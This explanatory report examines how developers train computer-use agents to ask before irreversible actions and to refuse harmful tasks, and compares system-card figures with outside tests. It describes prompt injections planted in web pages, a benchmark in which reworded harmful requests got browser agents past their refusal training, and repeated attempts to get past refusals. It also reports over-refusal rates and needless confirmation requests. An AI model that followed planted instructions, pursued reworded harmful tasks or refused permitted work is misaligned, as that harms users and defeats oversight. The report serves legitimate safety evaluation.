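# Safety training of computer-use agents: what developers report and what outside tests found

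## What computer-use agents are and what their system cards report

A computer-use agent is an AI model that operates a computer through the same interface a person uses. It reads screenshots, then clicks, types and scrolls in a browser or on a whole desktop. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released one in public beta in October 2024. OpenAI followed in January 2025, and Google released one to developers in October 2025. Earlier AI assistants acted mostly through connections that programmers had built one at a time. A computer-use agent doesn't need such connections, so a user can have it work in any online shop, mailbox or tax form that opens on a screen. It can therefore spend money, send messages and delete files, and it reads whatever strangers have put on the pages it visits.

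Developers try to make these agents safe partly by training them to ask before doing something irreversible, refuse harmful tasks, stay within what the user asked and ignore instructions planted in what they read. Most of what developers disclose about this is in system cards, documents that accompany a model or product and report its safety tests and safeguards. Google calls its version a model card.

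### From screenshot to click

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy black running shoes in size 42 for less than 100 euros. Software around the model takes a screenshot and sends it to the model with the request. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025), the announcement of the model behind its Operator product, divides the next steps into perception, reasoning and action. The screenshot joins the model's context, the text and images it works from. The model then writes a chain of thought, which is intermediate reasoning about the current and earlier screenshots, and chooses an action, such as clicking the shop's search box. The software performs the click and takes a new screenshot, and the loop repeats. Finding the shoes, choosing the size, filling in an address and reaching the checkout may take dozens of rounds. The loop ends when the model judges that it has finished or needs the user's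 input.

A computer-use model outputs a short command that names an action and a place on the screen, and ordinary code carries it out. Google's developer guide, *Computer use*, gives places on a grid that runs from 0 to 1,000 in each direction, so a click at (450, 120) on a screen of 1,440 by 900 pixels lands 648 pixels from the left edge and 108 from the top. Claude instead counted pixels. Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model* describes accurate counting as critical, because without it the model struggled to give mouse commands. On a shoe shop's page, a small error is enough to select the wrong size.

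An agent can also miss what happens between screenshots. Anthropic compared Claude's view of the screen to a flipbook because the model pieces together still images and can miss a brief notification. If the shop briefly shows a warning that the shoes cannot be returned, the agent may never see it.

Who runs the loop varies by product. In 2024, developers using Claude supplied the computer and sent the screenshots, as the programmer Simon Willison noted in *Initial explorations of Anthropic’s new Computer Use capability* (2024). Operator came with its own browser. This matters for safety because whoever runs the loop can inspect, delay or drop a command before it is carried out. Google's service can label a proposed action as allowed, blocked or needing the user's approval, but the developer's code still has to act on that label.

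### How developers train them

OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) describes two kinds of training. Supervised learning, in which a model imitates correct examples, teaches Operator to read a screen and click accurately. Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and is rewarded for good outcomes, adds reasoning, error correction and the ability to adapt to unexpected events.

For the supervised part, human trainers demonstrated how to solve tasks on a computer. *OpenCUA* (2025), an open-source project for building such agents, shows one way to turn demonstrations into training data. Its software records people working across three operating systems and more than 200 applications and websites, then splits each recording into state–action pairs, each of which matches what was on the screen with what the person did. It adds written reasoning to the pairs. A recording of somebody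 buying shoes would yield one pair for the click on the search box, another for the choice of size, and so on.

Imitation of this kind helps little when the live page differs from the recording. If size 42 has sold out in black, there may be no demonstration that covers the case, and the model has to decide whether to try another shop or go back to the user. Practice with a reward can teach it to make that decision, but it can also teach the wrong behaviour. For example, a reward that depends only on whether an order went through would favour an agent that buys the brown pair instead. The two paragraphs on Operator's training in OpenAI's system card don't describe the reward.

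Anthropic at first trained Claude to use only a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor, and kept the model off the internet during that training for safety reasons. Its researchers reported surprise at how quickly the skill carried over to other software. The first Claude that could use a web shop had therefore not practised on live shops in its computer-use training, so any caution it showed at the checkout also had to carry over from elsewhere.

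Developers add safety training on top of this. A chat model that has learned to decline dangerous questions has had little occasion to learn which clicks are dangerous. Clicking to open a size menu and clicking to place an order are the same kind of output, and the model can distinguish them only by what is on the screen. When OpenAI moved Operator to its newer o3 model in May 2025, the model already had the o3 family's safety training. In the system card addendum for that release, OpenAI (2025) reports that it then fine-tuned the model (trained it further on a narrower set of data) on examples of when to ask for confirmation and when to refuse. It also reused the data on harmful agent tasks from the first Operator.

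The other two developers describe similar additions more briefly. Anthropic's *Model Card Addendum* for the October 2024 release mentions training on adversarial interactions to counter planted instructions. Google further trained its general model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to control a browser. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use Model Card* (2025), this training also taught the model to recognise high-stakes actions, such as purchases, and to follow a developer's instruction to ask the user first.

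### Three sources of harm

Before writing safety data, OpenAI needed a policy on what the agent should do. It separated tasks, which are what the user wants (such as buying shoes), from actions, which are the steps along the way (such as opening the retailer's checkout page). It graded both by how much harm they could cause and how easily someone could undo it. The system card gives the shoe purchase as an example of modest risk, since a user who got the wrong pair would be annoyed but could return it.

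The card then sorts the dangers by who has gone wrong: the user, the model or the website.

A user may ask the agent for something harmful, such as buying the shoes with someone else's card details. Developers train agents to refuse such requests, but this training can also cause over-refusal, where the agent declines a request that the rules permit.

The model may also make mistakes when no one intends harm. It might misread a page and order the wrong size, or add an insurance policy the user never mentioned. OpenAI's examples range from a typo in an email to a large sum sent to the wrong party. To catch such errors, OpenAI trains the agent to ask for confirmation before an action with effects outside the conversation, so that the user can check the basket before the order is placed. Operator also declined a few kinds of task altogether, including bank transfers, because an error in them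 would do too much harm.

An attacker can also hide text in a web page. For example, a product review might tell an agent that is buying shoes to abandon the purchase and send the buyer's home address to a stranger. This is called a prompt injection, and developers train the model to recognise such text as part of the page and carry on with the user's request.

The pairing of safeguards with dangers is looser in practice. Asking the user for confirmation also helps against a prompt injection if the attack needs a step for which the agent must ask, and OpenAI relies on this. Developers also classify the dangers differently. In its announcement of the Operator model, OpenAI treats hostile websites as a kind of model mistake. Google published two different lists for the same model on 7 October 2025. Google DeepMind's *Introducing the Gemini 2.5 Computer Use model* (2025) lists misuse by users,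 unexpected model behaviour, and prompt injections. The model card puts prompt injection under intentional misuse and lists the release of sensitive or harmful information in its place. A figure for "misuse" in one document may therefore include attacks that another document counts under a different category.

### Safeguards and the measures in a card

Refusals, confirmations and resistance to prompt injections are model-level safeguards when they come from training. System-level safeguards are the monitors, blocks and supervision that a developer places around the model. OpenAI used both for Operator. It trained the model to request confirmation before submitting an order, and it also blocked many gambling sites and gun retailers and ran a second model that paused the agent when the screen looked suspicious. A confirmation can come from either level. At Google, the trained model may request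 one, or a separate safety service may require it.

The reported attack success rate depends on whether it covers the model alone or the whole system. Suppose an agent visits 100 online shoe shops, each with one planted instruction (all figures in this and the next four paragraphs are invented). The model ignores 80 of the instructions unaided, a monitor stops 15 of the other 20, and the attacker succeeds in the remaining 5. The rate is 20% for the model alone and 5% for the whole system, and a developer could truthfully report either.

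Both percentages are attack success rates, meaning the share of attacks, or of test scenarios, in which the attacker reaches his goal. The choice of unit can affect the rate as much as the safeguards do. If a tester attacks each of 10 scenarios 10 times, and eight attacks succeed across four scenarios, the rate is 8% per attack and 40% per scenario.

Recall and precision measure how well a system picks out the right cases, whether it is an agent deciding when to ask for confirmation or a monitor looking for attacks. Recall is the share of real cases that the system catches, and precision is the share of the cases it flags that are real. If a test contains 50 steps that need a confirmation and the agent asks at 45 of them, its confirmation recall is 45/50, or 90%. If it also asks at 15 steps that don't need one, such as opening the size chart, it has asked 60 times and its precision is 45/60,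 or 75%. An agent can reach 100% recall by asking before every click, but it would then save its user little work.

Precision also depends on how common attacks are. For example, suppose a monitor catches 90% of screens with an attack and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless ones. On a test set of 100 screens of each kind, it would give 90 correct alarms and one false one, a precision of about 99%.

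In daily use, 10 screens in 10,000 might carry an attack. The same monitor would then give 9 correct alarms and about 100 false ones, so its precision would fall to roughly 8%.

Developers report such measures in system cards, along with the limits they know of. Google DeepMind says its model cards are meant to provide essential information on limitations, mitigations and safety performance, and it may revise a card after publication. The Operator card also describes red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail. OpenAI's staff first worked on a model without safeguards, and outside testers from twenty countries then tried to get around the safeguards OpenAI had added. The outside testers sometimes used mock websites and emails to avoid real damage, and OpenAI concedes that their findings may therefore miss the worst real-world outcomes. The developer designs most of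 the tests in a card and writes up all of them, which is a good reason to compare its figures with those of outsiders.

### The main releases

- 22 October 2024: computer use in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a beta for developers. The date is from the AI Agent Index's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024-10-22)*, an entry in a catalogue of AI agents.
- 23 January 2025: Operator, OpenAI's browser agent, at first for Pro subscribers in the United States.
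- 23 May 2025: o3 Operator, the same product with a newer model inside. Developers who reached the agent through OpenAI's programming interface kept the older one.
- July 2025: ChatGPT agent, OpenAI's successor to Operator.
- 7 October 2025: Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, a specialised Google model, mainly for browsers.
- 5 March 2026: GPT-5.4, with what The Next Web's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.4 sets new records on professional benchmarks* (2026) calls native computer use.
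- 24 June 2026: computer use as a built-in tool of Gemini 3.5 Flash, for browsers, phones and desktops.
- July 2026: Claude Opus 5, from Anthropic.
- 3 September 2026: GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI presented computer use as a particularly important part of what was new, as Forlini reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (2026).
- 30 September 2026: Gemini 4 Argon, which Google's guide lists as its most capable model for computer use. The guide recommends the smaller Gemini 3.8 Flash for most such work.

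The agents became far more competent over these two years. OSWorld is a benchmark of everyday tasks in desktop software on which people succeed about 72% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 14.9% on it in October 2024, and OpenAI's agent scored 38.1% three months later. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reports 75.0% on OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of the test, so the last figure is not strictly comparable. An agent that completes three tasks in four will usually reach the pay button, so its training on when to stop and ask matters more than it did when agents often stalled earlier in the task.

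Computer use also moved from specialised models into general ones. *Introducing computer use in Gemini 3.5 Flash* (Quiros, 2026) describes this move at Google. The move also affected how system cards cover computer use. OpenAI gave Operator its own sixteen-page card. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), for a general model from April of that year, covers user confirmations during computer use in a section that starts on page 8 and ends by page 9.

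## Asking the user before an irreversible action

OpenAI graded tasks and actions by severity and reversibility, and used the grades to define three possible responses. If a whole task is too risky, the agent refuses it. OpenAI's example is buying or selling stocks. If the task is acceptable but contains a risky step, the agent asks for confirmation before that step. It does everything else without asking. In the running shoes example, the agent searches, picks the size and fills in the address on its own, then stops at the button that places the order.

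"Irreversible" only loosely describes the actions an agent should stop and ask the user about. OpenAI's list of these actions includes sending emails, deleting calendar events and making purchases, though a buyer can usually return an item such as shoes.

Asking for confirmation also differs from handing over control. When the agent asks for confirmation, the user decides and the agent acts, whereas in a handover the user does the step themselves, such as typing a password or solving a CAPTCHA (a puzzle websites use to block programs). OpenAI blurs this distinction in announcing the model behind Operator, listing login details and CAPTCHAs among the steps for which the model seeks "user confirmation".

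The instructions inside the product were clearer. In *ChatGPT Operator system prompt*, Willison (2025) quoted the standing instructions that the model received along with a user's requests. Under these instructions, the user must take over for CAPTCHAs. The security researcher Johann Rehberger captured the text within three days of the launch. Because he made it public, not OpenAI, it is evidence of what Operator ran on that week, and OpenAI may have changed it since.

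### Four cases near the line

Under the captured instructions, Operator had to ask before the final step of any task with external side effects. The examples were purchases, deletions, edits to data, appointments, messages, account changes and file moves. Operator was not to ask before intermediate steps.

The only exemption the instructions name is adding an item to a cart. The click changes the cart on the shop's server, an effect outside the conversation, but the user can undo it with another click and will see the cart again before paying. The exemption depends on that chance to review the cart. Some shops have a button that adds an item and pays for it at once, so the agent has to recognize that what looks like an intermediate step completes the purchase.

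Saving a draft looks just as harmless, but other people can sometimes see the text before the agent asks for approval. In one of the two sample exchanges in the Operator card, a user asks for an email requesting a password reset, and the agent writes a draft, which nobody else has seen, and then asks whether to send it. If the user instead asks for a new paragraph in a document that colleagues have open, they see the text as the agent types it, and there is no separate sending step before which the agent could ask. A rule that covers "editing data" would have the agent ask before typing, but few users would want that for every paragraph.

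Bulk edits are harder because reversibility depends on how many items the agent changes. A user can easily put a label back on one email, but if the agent strips it from two thousand, the user may have no record of which ones had it. An agent that judges each click separately will find no reason to ask. In OpenAI's other sample exchange, the agent treats a batch as a unit. When the user tells it to delete all emails under one label, it selects them and asks before deleting. The user has already ordered the deletion, so the confirmation lets them check that the agent selected the right emails.

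The final-step rule works worst for typing, because a web page can transmit each character as it is typed, as many search boxes do. A confirmation before the user presses "submit" then comes after the data has left. An attack on Operator in 2025 relied on such a page. More broadly, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) counts it as a mistake if the agent types personal information the user didn't expect to share into a form.

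OpenAI's tests for mistaken data sharing are small. Its staff manually tested ChatGPT agent on eight tasks with a high risk of such sharing, and it passed all eight. An agent that leaked data in one of every four such tasks would still pass all eight about 10% of the time. For o3 Operator, OpenAI reviewed nine scenarios, judged the remaining risk low, and said that confirmations before final actions had removed most of the risk. That reasoning doesn't hold for pages that transmit text before the form is submitted. On those pages, the agent would have to ask before typing, and it would have to know which text is private and which sites the user trusts with it.

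### What confirmations were worth to Operator

To find out how often Operator made mistakes, OpenAI ran it without safeguards on 100 prompts that resembled expected use, such as purchases and email management. It found 13 errors that caused some nuisance. A user could have reversed eight of them within a few minutes. The other five were to some degree irreversible, or possibly severe:

- an email to the wrong recipient
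- two bulk removals of email labels
- a reminder to take medication, set for the wrong date
- the wrong item in a food delivery order

With only 100 prompts, the rates are imprecise. If no prompt produced more than one of the five serious errors, the 95% confidence interval around 5% runs from about 2% to 11%. OpenAI also chose the prompts to match how it expected people to use Operator, before many people had used it.

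OpenAI then trained the model to ask for confirmation and tested it on 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action. Average confirmation recall was 92%. If that is an average over all the tasks, the model failed to ask in about 49 of them. If it is an average of the 20 category scores, the number of failures could be higher or lower, because small categories would count as much as large ones.

In the same card, OpenAI says that confirmations reduce the risk from model mistakes by approximately 90%. It gives no calculation next to the claim. The figure is close to the 92% recall, but recall alone cannot produce it, because a confirmation prevents an error only if the agent asks and the user then notices that something is wrong. If the agent asks at 92% of errors, users would have to catch about 98% of those (0.90 / 0.92) to prevent 90% of all errors.

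The table applies the same formula to other values of *c*, starting from Operator's five serious errors in 100 tasks.

| Share of shown errors that users catch | Share of all errors prevented | Serious errors left per 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 92% | 0.4 |
| 98% | 90% | 0.5 |
| 80% | 74% | 1.3 |
| 50% | 46% | 2.7 |
| 20% | 18% | 4.1 |

A catch rate of 98% seems optimistic for Operator's mix of errors, because some would be harder to catch than others. A user will probably notice the wrong dish in a food order. Noticing a wrong date on a medication reminder takes a moment's thought, and hardly anybody will read through a list of several hundred emails to check whether each should lose its label.

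The formula also assumes that the agent asks as often when it is making a mistake as when it isn't, which may not be true. For example, if the agent misreads a "Place order" button as "Continue", it will see no reason to ask before clicking and will place an order the user hasn't checked. Recall on such cases could be well below 92%, and an evaluation made up mostly of pages that the agent reads correctly wouldn't reveal it.

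The 90% figure refers to risk, which takes the severity of errors into account. OpenAI might therefore defend it on the grounds that the agent may ask more reliably about severe actions. Later results support that for payments, but the user still has to catch the error. Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI says only that it believes asking this often "significantly reduces" the risk of harm. The 607-task test supports this more cautious claim.

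### Recall in Operator's successors

When OpenAI put the o3 model into Operator in May 2025, it reran the confirmation test and reported 94%, up from 92%. The agent asked before every financial transaction in the test. Two months later, OpenAI reported 91.0% for ChatGPT agent, along with new scores for both older agents.

| Agent | Recall reported at release | Recall reported in July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
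| Operator with GPT-4o | 92% | 90.8% |
| Operator with o3 | 94% | 92.1% |
| ChatGPT agent | 91.0% | 91.0% |

ChatGPT agent scored 1.1 points below its predecessor on the July figures, compared with three points below on the release figures. Both Operators scored lower in July than at release, which suggests that OpenAI had changed the test or how it was scored. At these scores, a test of 607 tasks has a margin of error of about two percentage points in either direction, so the differences in the table are too small to rank the three agents with any confidence.

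OpenAI says the 91.0% is an underestimate because a large fraction of the recorded failures were false negatives, cases wrongly scored as misses. If half of the failures were false negatives, true recall would be about 95.5%, but the card doesn't give the actual fraction. The same fault may have lowered the Operator scores too, which would leave the comparison between agents roughly unchanged.

For critical actions, ChatGPT agent scored 100.0% on changes to permissions (such as who can open a shared document), 99.9% on high-stakes communications and 100.0% on financial transactions. The card's table omits the number of cases, and a perfect score is weaker evidence when there are few. An agent that misses nothing in 300 cases could still have a true miss rate as high as 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. With 30 cases, the rate could be nearly 10%.

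By mid-2025, OpenAI's agents asked before almost every payment in its tests. When they failed to ask, it was mostly before one of the many lesser actions. Operator's baseline errors suggest that these actions still matter, because only two of its five serious errors, the email and the food order, involved a message or a payment. The others were label edits and a reminder.

### Several confirmations in one task

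Recall describes a single step, but many tasks have more than one step that needs confirmation. To reorganise a user's work trip, for example, an agent might have to cancel a hotel, book another, change a train ticket, move a meeting and email the people due to attend. If the agent has a 92% chance of asking before each step, and the steps are independent, the chance that it asks all five times is 0.92⁵, or about 66%. In about one trip in three, it would take at least one step without the user's approval. The chance of asking all five times is 73% if recall is 94% per step, and 62% if it is 91%.

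In practice, misses are unlikely to be independent, because they tend to have a common cause. An agent that doesn't treat moving a meeting as risky will probably fail to ask before moving any meeting. Suppose that 16 of the 20 categories in OpenAI's test had a recall of 95% and the other four had a recall of 80%. The average would still be 92%. If we treat the steps within a category as independent, a user with five tasks from the stronger categories would get all five confirmations 77% of the time, while a user with five tasks from the weaker ones would get them all 33% of the time.

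A user's earlier answer can also affect whether the agent asks again. Suppose a task calls for five confirmations and the user answers the second with "yes, go ahead with the rest." The user may have approved all the remaining steps or may only have meant the next one. An agent that assumes the broader meaning will skip the last three confirmations.

With 92% recall at each of the five steps, the agent asks for all five confirmations in 60% to 92% of tasks, depending on how the misses are distributed. If no two misses fall in the same task, 5 × 8% = 40% of tasks contain a miss. If the misses always fall together, only 8% of tasks are affected, but in those the agent never asks and the user has no protection. Determining which case applies would require recall figures for whole tasks, or at least for all 20 categories.

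### From a trained policy to a supplied one

Until March 2026, OpenAI trained a single confirmation policy into its models. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) explains that OpenAI now trains the model to follow confirmation policies given as written instructions. OpenAI writes one for high-risk actions on its platform, and a developer who builds a product on the model can add another. When instructions conflict, OpenAI trains its models to put its own first, then the developer's, then the user's.

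A shop that uses the model for customer service could, for example, let it refund up to 20 euros without asking and require approval for larger refunds. Under the older method, the shop would have had to accept whatever threshold the model had learned.

OpenAI made the change partly for speed. It can fix a gap in the policy by editing the text, whereas a policy that exists only in the model's training takes more training to correct. OpenAI also wanted developers to be able to adapt the policy to their products. It says users might one day set their own, for example to make it stricter in some areas, but it did not offer this at launch.

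The instructions captured from Operator in January 2025 already contained written rules on confirmations, alongside a policy the model had learned in training. GPT-5.4, by contrast, has to handle policies that vary from one product to the next.

OpenAI built a new version of its confirmation test for this release and also ran it on two earlier models for comparison. It published results for GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and later added the three GPT-5.6 models (Sol, Terra and Luna). A perfect score is 1.00.

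| Model | Financial transactions | High-stakes communication | General confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.93 |

The 0.94 in the last column cannot show an improvement on ChatGPT agent's 91.0% because the test is new. The scores within the table don't show an upward trend either. GPT-5.4 scored the same as GPT-5.2, so the new method made the policy easier to change without making the model ask more reliably. Two GPT-5.6 models scored only 0.98 on financial transactions, which would mean that they failed to ask about one payment in fifty. That may be due to chance. The cards don't state how many cases each column contains, but if there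 were 100, a difference between two misses and none would be unremarkable.

The new method also moves part of the risk to developers. A high score shows that a model follows the policy it received in the test, but such a model will also follow a careless policy. If the customer-service shop's policy doesn't mention changes of delivery address, the agent may make them without asking, unless OpenAI's own policy covers them.

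The developer's software must also pass the agent's question to a person and return the answer. In the loop that OpenAI recommends, the model can return several actions at once, and the software runs them in order before it sends a new screenshot. A developer who wants a person to approve one of those actions has to check the batch before running it. One sample program in OpenAI's documentation stops if a safety check is pending, and the documentation advises adding human approval only where the application can handle it. In another sample, the model fills in a visitor's badge, and the "confirmation" comes from code that permits only that form's controls and one visitor's name. That restriction is sensible for a badge, but no person reviews the agent's actions before it takes them.

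In a post on OpenAI's developer forum, *How to Acknowledge “Confirming action with user” When No pending_safety_checks Are Present?*, a developer reports that the preview version of OpenAI's computer-use model sometimes stopped to confirm an action with the user, even when the action was only to take a screenshot. The message carried no safety check that the program could acknowledge, and the developer found nothing in the documentation about how to reply, so the task got stuck. This is one developer's report about an early model, but a developer in that position would be tempted to make the software answer "yes" to everything.

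OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests of whether agents with a confirmation policy cause harm. The agents worked in realistic workplace software, including email, messaging and sales applications, with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions. Every task had a safe way to finish. GPT-5.6 Sol made unauthorised transactions at a rate of 7.4% with the default confirmation policy and 38.0% without it. Astra's rate with the policy was 4.3%.

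Sol also scored 0.98 for confirming financial transactions. Both results can be right, because OpenAI designed the workplace tests to be adversarial. An agent may reliably ask before buying something on an ordinary checkout page, but not when similar accounts and partly stated permissions make the purchase harder to recognize. A recall of 0.98 on one test therefore gives little assurance about the agent's behavior elsewhere. A user who gives vague instructions is probably closer to the workplace tests than to the confirmation test, although OpenAI deliberately made the workplace tests harder than normal use.

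Later that month OpenAI launched "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra and work for long periods without supervision, and wrote a separate confirmation policy for them. In early trials, red-teamers found weaknesses in how dots handled sensitive disclosures and asked for confirmation. OpenAI could revise the policy without retraining the model because the policy was not set by training alone. After revising it, OpenAI retested selected scenarios, including some in which the user had told the agent never to ask permission, and reports that the revision mitigated the problems in those scenarios.

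### Google's and Anthropic's agents

Five months before GPT-5.4, Google trained Gemini 2.5 Computer Use to ask for confirmation according to developers' instructions. Google DeepMind counts purchases, file downloads and messages sent for the user as high-stakes actions. Developers have much the same responsibility as with GPT-5.4, although Google's separate safety service can also require confirmation.

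Unlike OpenAI's definition, Google's list of actions for that service includes access to sensitive information such as health or financial records. An agent that asks only before actions with lasting effects would open a medical record without asking, because opening it changes nothing. But once the record is on the screen, it is also in the model's context, where a later mistake or a planted instruction could expose it.

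The Gemini card allows the confirmation to come from "a developer or user". This may make no difference to a company that automates its own invoices, but in a consumer app, the app's maker could approve a step on the consumer's behalf. Google's terms forbid developers to bypass a human confirmation where one is required, but they don't technically prevent it. The card reports no recall for confirmations, so Google's training cannot be compared with OpenAI's on this measure.

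Anthropic's first release gave developers even more control. They ran the agent loop themselves, so they could hold back any click until a person approved it, regardless of what Claude had learned about asking. Claude's adversarial training dealt with planted instructions. Resisting those is a separate skill from asking before acting, since an agent that ignores every planted instruction can still order the wrong shoes without asking.

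### Whether users read what they approve

Even when the agent asks, the user may not pay attention to the question. People who receive many requests, nearly all of them fine, tend to start approving them without reading. This is called approval fatigue.

Operator's baseline gives an idea of how few confirmations would contain an error for the user to catch. Suppose each of the 100 tasks had led to two confirmations and every error had appeared in one of them. The user would have answered 200 questions, of which 13 contained an error and five a serious one. A user who approved everything unread would have let a serious error through once in 40 questions. If a better model made half as many mistakes, it would be once in 80, and the user would have even less reason to look closely.

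For this reason, higher recall doesn't always mean more safety. In an invented example, an agent asks the user before 92% of its errors, and the user catches 80% of the errors he is shown, so together they stop about 74% of all errors. If the developer raises recall to 99% by having the agent ask three times as often, and the user grows careless and catches only 60%, they stop about 59%. The system card would report that recall rose seven points, even though the user was less protected. Nobody can tell how realistic these figures are without measuring how often users catch errors.

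OpenAI's confirmation tables for these models don't report how often an agent asks when it doesn't have to, which readers would need to know to judge the trade-off. OpenAI does regard needless questions as a fault. In a check on ordinary ChatGPT conversations, which did not cover computer use, it listed "Requesting Unnecessary Confirmations" as a deceptive behaviour after finding that GPT-5.1 Thinking did this.

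Products also let users turn off some of these questions. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, asks before using an application on someone's computer. According to OpenAI's guide, the user can choose "Always allow" to avoid being asked about that application again, though Codex may still ask before sensitive or disruptive actions. Permission to use an application is easy to confuse with permission to take a particular action in it. A user who has allowed the agent to open the mail program may believe he has no more to decide about email, but his protection comes from being asked before the agent sends a particular message to a particular person.

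The accounts from outside OpenAI are anecdotal. After reading the captured instructions, Willison said that Operator "asks users for confirmation a lot", and the developer on the forum got a confirmation request for a screenshot. Neither measured how often an agent asks when it should, or how users respond.

Researchers could run a simple, direct test of whether users catch errors in confirmations. They would give people an agent for a week of ordinary errands, insert a known number of wrong recipients, dates and amounts into its confirmations, and count how many the participants approved. The Operator card's account of confirmations describes no such test, although the claimed 90% reduction depends on users catching these errors.

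Such a test could also compare different wordings of the question. In Operator's sample exchange about deleting emails, the agent says it has selected all the emails under the label and asks whether to proceed, but it doesn't say how many there are. A user who expected 40 and read "4,000" would have a good chance of noticing the mistake, even after answering many other questions that day.

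## Refusing harmful tasks

Asking the user to confirm an action prevents harm only if the user wants to avoid that harm. Someone who has told an agent to buy illegal drugs will approve the order when asked, so the agent has to refuse the task.

### Three kinds of refusal

Developers train agents to refuse for three different reasons.

Some users ask agents for harmful content, such as a threatening letter to a neighbour. Chatbots that can't operate a computer receive such requests too, and developers have for years been training them to decline.

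Some requests are for harmful actions. In an example that OpenAI published with Operator, a user asks it to have a regulated chemical delivered to his home for "personal research purposes", and it declines. Placing the order would only require typing a quantity and an address into a form, so the harm would come from the delivery rather than the text.

Agents also refuse some lawful tasks, such as bank transfers, because a mistake would do too much harm. OpenAI called these "proactive refusals" and presented them as a choice for an early stage of the product. The case for them weakens as agents make fewer mistakes, unlike the case for refusing to buy illegal drugs, because a more competent agent is also better at helping people commit crimes.

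For some tasks, only the purpose separates a harmful action from a harmless one. OpenAI's policy for ChatGPT agent forbids online research into personal data that people strongly expect to stay private. An agent would take much the same steps to find a plumber's phone number as to find a former partner's new address, so it has to judge the purpose from what the user has told it rather than from the search page.

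### Why a refusal in conversation may not carry over

Refusal training for chat models pairs dangerous requests with replies that decline them. An agent receives the request once, at the start, and then mostly outputs clicks and keystrokes. Suppose a user wants a dozen false one-star reviews of a rival's restaurant. A chat model would have to write all twelve in one reply, where the deceit is obvious. An agent opens a review site, creates an account, picks a star rating and types a short complaint about the food. By then the request may be twenty screenshots back, and the current screenshot shows an ordinary form of a kind the agent has learned to complete.

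In *Refusal-trained LLMs are easily jailbroken as browser agents*, Kumar and colleagues (2024) compared how models respond to harmful requests as chatbots and as browser agents. Their benchmark, BrowserART, consists of 100 harmful behaviours. Models that declined such requests as chatbots often pursued them in a browser. When people reworded the requests to get past refusals, an agent built on GPT-4o attempted 98 of the 100 behaviours and one built on o1-preview attempted 63. Those two figures reflect both the browser setting and the rewording.

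BrowserART appeared three months before Operator and tested GPT-4o without the safety training for computer use that OpenAI later added. None of the models it tested is described in a computer-use card. Its results show how far safety training for chat alone carried over to computer use in 2024, and give developers a good reason to test actions separately.

Saban (2026), in *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents*, cites a finding by Cartagena and Teixeira that models that behave safely in text don't reliably do so in tool calls, the commands they send to other software.

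An agent can also do better at refusing harmful tasks than at avoiding unsafe output in conversation. In OpenAI's tests, o3 Operator scored 100% for refusing to search for sensitive personal data. In conversation, it avoided unsafe output on only 92% of prompts in one category of personal data, where the ordinary o3 model scored 100%. The prompts differed between the two tests, so the results don't prove that computer-use training caused the lower score in conversation, but they do show that neither score can substitute for the other.

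### OpenAI's refusal rates

OpenAI first checked that Operator met the standard the company already applied to harmful conversations in ChatGPT. The company then wrote tests for harmful actions, in which the harmful request came either at the start of a conversation or partway through. Operator refused 97% of requests for illicit activities, 97% of requests for prohibited dealings in regulated goods, and all requests for sensitive personal data.

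In a separate test set of lawful but high-risk tasks, such as banking transactions and high-stakes decisions, Operator refused 94%. OpenAI generated this set synthetically, so its requests may be clearer than those of real users.

The two later agents took some of the same tests. A dash in the table means OpenAI's results on harmful tasks include no matching score.

| Test | Operator with GPT-4o | Operator with o3 | ChatGPT agent |
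|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses illicit activities | 97% | 100% | – |
| Refuses prohibited financial activities | 97% | 100% | – |
| Refuses searches for sensitive personal data | 100% | 100% | – |
| Refuses high-stakes financial tasks | 92% | 98% | 89% |
| Over-refusal (lower is better) | 30% | 13% | – |

OpenAI reported that in new tests, ChatGPT agent refused 98.5% of tasks that would invade someone's privacy and 97.0% of disallowed financial tasks such as gambling. It also passed all 10 manual tests on decisions about housing, jobs or credit based on highly sensitive personal data, though 10 tests are too few to rule out frequent failures.

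ChatGPT agent refused 89% of high-stakes financial tasks, compared with 98% for o3 Operator, which is the clearest step backwards in these results. OpenAI doesn't give the number of tasks next to the score. Chance would rarely produce such a gap if each agent faced 100 tasks, but it could explain the gap if each faced 40. A policy change probably isn't the explanation, because OpenAI still listed account transfers among the things the agent should not do.

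Confirmation requests are a second safeguard for this kind of task, but not for tasks where the user intends the harm. In OpenAI's test, ChatGPT agent asked for confirmation before every financial transaction, so if it wrongly accepted a transfer, the user would probably still get to check the account number.

A malicious user can also try again. If an agent refused 97% of attempts and each attempt were independent, someone who tried 20 times would have a 46% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.97²⁰). As with missed confirmations, the failures probably cluster on certain requests. A persistent user would then have to find one of the few requests that the agent nearly always accepts, and could use each refusal to narrow the search.

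The difficulty of the test requests matters as much as their number. On OpenAI's standard chat test, ChatGPT agent gave no unsafe answers to requests about non-violent crime. On a harder set modelled on real conversations with several turns, it avoided unsafe answers in the same category 82.6% of the time. OpenAI planned to stop publishing the standard set because nearly perfect scores no longer showed whether a model was improving. The agentic tests on which o3 Operator scored 100% may no longer show improvement either.

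OpenAI has published two over-refusal figures for the older Operator, but they probably measure different things, so the lower second figure doesn't show that the agent improved. In January 2025, OpenAI reported that Operator avoided over-refusal 55% of the time on ChatGPT's standard test, which implies an over-refusal rate of 45%. Four months later, it reported a rate of 30% for the same agent in a table about harmful agent tasks.

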